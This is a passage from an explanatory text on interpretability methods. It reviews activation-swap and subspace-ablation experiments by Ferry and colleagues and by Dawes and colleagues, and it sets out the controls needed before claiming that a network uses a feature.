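The hard feature needed a much smaller edit. In the invented example, switching $a$ between its two values takes a shift of 10, while switching $b$ takes a shift of only 2. A feature that accounts for a small share of the variance can therefore be changed by a smaller disturbance, but it can still be important.

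### Objects made of parts

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, used edits to test whether a network builds one level of a hierarchy from the level below. Their transformer has three layers, with two heads per layer and 64-dimensional vectors. A two-layer version restored 89% of the test boards without error, compared with 91% for the three-layer version, but they analysed only the three-layer model.

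Each input is a square board of tokens with a uniform background and one or more objects. There are ten root objects, each a fixed 3 × 3 arrangement of tokens, and five composite objects, each a fixed 2 × 2 arrangement of root objects. Some tokens are hidden, and the network has to restore them. The same token can occur in several root objects, so the network has to use the surrounding tokens to work out which object a token belongs to.

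Ferry and colleagues call a token's root object its level-1 feature and its composite object its level-2 feature. When a whole root object is hidden, the three visible root objects can identify the composite, which determines the hidden one. The level-2 feature could be decoded only when training included such cases. When training hid only scattered tokens, the rest of the same root object was usually enough to restore them.

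To test level 1, Ferry and colleagues used two boards with the same layout, one with object A and one with object B, and hid the same token in both. Partway through the computation, they swapped some entries between the hidden token's two vectors. If those entries encode the object, the network should restore B's token on the board with A, and vice versa.

In the two cases shown in detail, the exchange worked with the 10 to 20 entries that a probe ranked as most informative about the object. With random entries, it took about 40 of the 64, and it worked then because it replaced most of the vector. Exchanging entries that encoded the token's identity had a much weaker effect. The exchange also worked when the inserted values were averaged over B's tokens, so it did not work simply by supplying the correct token.

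Probes could read the root object from visible tokens almost perfectly after the first layer's attention, but edits to a single hidden token had their strongest effect around the last layer's attention. Edits in earlier layers were much more effective when they changed all the object's tokens together. When only one token was edited, later attention probably restored the lost information from neighbouring tokens. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a feature.

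The level 2 intervention replaced the composite's representation in the hidden tokens with that of another composite. If the network uses this information, it should then restore the corresponding part of the other composite. The edit had this effect at the second layer's attention. Probes could still read the composite at later stages, but editing it there had little or no effect. The information apparently remained after the network had finished using it.

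### Building the whole from its parts

Ferry and colleagues next asked whether the network derives the composite from the root objects or directly from the tokens. Just before the second layer's attention, they changed the level-1 feature of the visible tokens along a single direction. Using probes, they confirmed that the edit had altered the root object but left the tokens' identities intact. In all four runs, they could then no longer reliably decode the composite with a probe at the next stage, which supports the claim that level 1 is necessary for level 2.

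A sufficiency test replaced each visible token's vector with the average for its root object, which removed information about which token was at which place. The network still produced the right composite feature with these averages, but not with averages from the wrong root objects.

The average for a root object may still contain a blend of its nine tokens' identities, so the sufficiency test alone can't rule out a direct route from the tokens. The necessity test helps address this, because the composite feature disappeared even though the token information remained. However, both tests measure only whether the correct composite can be read. A stronger test would replace the visible parts' level-1 features with those of another composite and check whether the probe then identifies that composite.

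The last step is to restore a hidden part from the composite. Ferry and colleagues edited either level 1 or level 2 in the hidden tokens at the second layer's attention, then measured how well a probe could read the root object later. Either edit greatly reduced the probe's accuracy, while edits along random directions had little or no effect. In two of the four runs, editing level 2 damaged the later level-1 feature more than editing level 1 directly did. In the other two, the effects were comparable.

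Edits to level 2 tended to change level 1 as well. In the runs with comparable effects, this side effect might explain the whole result. It is a less convincing explanation in the other two runs, where it would have to do more damage than an edit aimed at level 1. But the level-1 edit changed only one direction, and distinguishing ten objects can take up to nine directions, so some level-1 information may have survived.

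The evidence that the network uses the composite to recover a missing part is therefore weaker than the evidence that it builds the composite from visible parts. Ferry and colleagues could not run a similar sufficiency test for the recovery step, because restoring a token also requires the token's position within the root object.

### Removing a hierarchical subspace

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchy in pretrained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are very different from two-layer transformers, but the study is relevant because it compares its edit with several alternatives. The models had to name the shortest path between nodes in a small binary tree with shuffled labels. The best model gave exactly the right path 88.5% of the time.

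At each layer, Dawes and colleagues took the vectors for the nodes in the model's answer and reduced them to their ten leading principal components, which contained about 90% of the variance in most layers. Within these, one probe found up to five dimensions in which the distance between two vectors approximates the number of steps between the nodes. Another found a direction for a node's depth in the tree. Together, these form a subspace $H$ of up to six dimensions. Let $P_H$ be the projection onto $H$. The researchers removed this part of the vector at one layer whenever the model ran:

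$$x'=(I-P_H)\,x$$

They compared removing $H$ with removing the same number of random directions, the leading components of the model's whole reasoning text, the leading components of the node vectors, or the entire vector. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing $H$ reduced accuracy about as much as removing the leading components of the reasoning text. Removing the leading components of the node vectors reduced it somewhat more, and removing the entire vector reduced it to zero.

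The random control is weak because it matches the number of directions removed but not the amount of variance lost. The models' vectors have more than a thousand dimensions, so six random directions contain on average less than 1% of the variance. $H$ lies within ten directions that contain about 90% of it.

Removing the leading components of the node vectors, a more demanding comparison, did more damage than removing $H$, although nobody had selected those components for hierarchy. The ablation of $H$ therefore shows that it contains information the model needs, but not that this information is specifically hierarchical. A random six-dimensional subspace within the same ten components would be a closer match to $H$.

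When Dawes and colleagues increased the number of principal components from 10 to 50, the probes became more accurate, but removing the subspace the probes found changed the logits much less than it had with 10 components.

They also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They derived the hierarchy from another language model's judgments about which reasoning steps depended on which. Removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.49 percentage points in a reasoning model, compared with 2.75 for random directions. In a chat model, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. These tests included only problems that the model had originally solved, so they could detect new mistakes but not corrections.

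A test with HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, shows why this matters. The researchers asked a model 82 questions about common ancestors in trees. The numbers of answers below follow from the percentages they report:

| | Originally correct answers still correct | Originally wrong answers now correct | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33 of 33 | 0 of 49 | 33 |
| $H$ removed | 17 of 33 | 16 of 49 | 33 |
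| Random directions removed | 24 of 33 | 11 of 49 | 35 |

Removing $H$ changed more answers than removing random directions did, but it left overall accuracy unchanged. A test on only the 33 originally correct answers would have shown a large drop in accuracy. Dawes and colleagues describe the causal evidence outside the synthetic trees as exploratory.

### Controls for a claim of use

The effect of an edit must be compared with that of random edits, because any large enough disturbance can harm a network. Suppose the vector $(5a, 2c, b)$ were part of a 64-dimensional one. A random shift of length 10, the distance between the two values of $5a$, would almost never reverse $a$ but would reverse $b$ about 21% of the time. Features with little variance are the easiest to damage by accident. A random edit should therefore match the real one in the number of directions and in either size or the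 variance it removes.

The experimenter also needs to check that the edit leaves other features intact. In the tree task, the answer is a list of node labels, so removing $H$ could cause mistakes by damaging the labels rather than the hierarchy. Probing for the labels before and after the edit would help distinguish these cases. Ferry and colleagues, for example, confirmed that their level-1 edit preserved the tokens' identities.

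The most specific evidence is a change in output that the experimenter predicted beforehand. Many kinds of damage can lower accuracy, but few would make a network restore the matching token of another object. Tang and colleagues' position swap similarly predicted which colours would gain and lose. The experiments in this section meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Edit | Matched random edit | Check on other features | Predicted change in output |
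|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing an easy or hard feature (Lampinen and colleagues) | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanging root objects (Ferry and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for token identity | Yes |
| Editing level 2 to test later level 1 (Ferry and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but level 1 often changed too | No, measured with a probe |
| Removing the tree subspace (Dawes and colleagues) | Only in number of directions | Not reported | No, only lower accuracy |

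Even an edit that meets all three requirements shows only that the network uses this feature; the network may also use others. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to edit with PCA, regression or clustering, so the biases of those methods also affect which features researchers test. A strong edit can also overwhelm the contributions of other features and make one mechanism look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, across many conditions. In the two-feature network, someone who had edited only the easy feature would then notice that half the answers remained unexplained.
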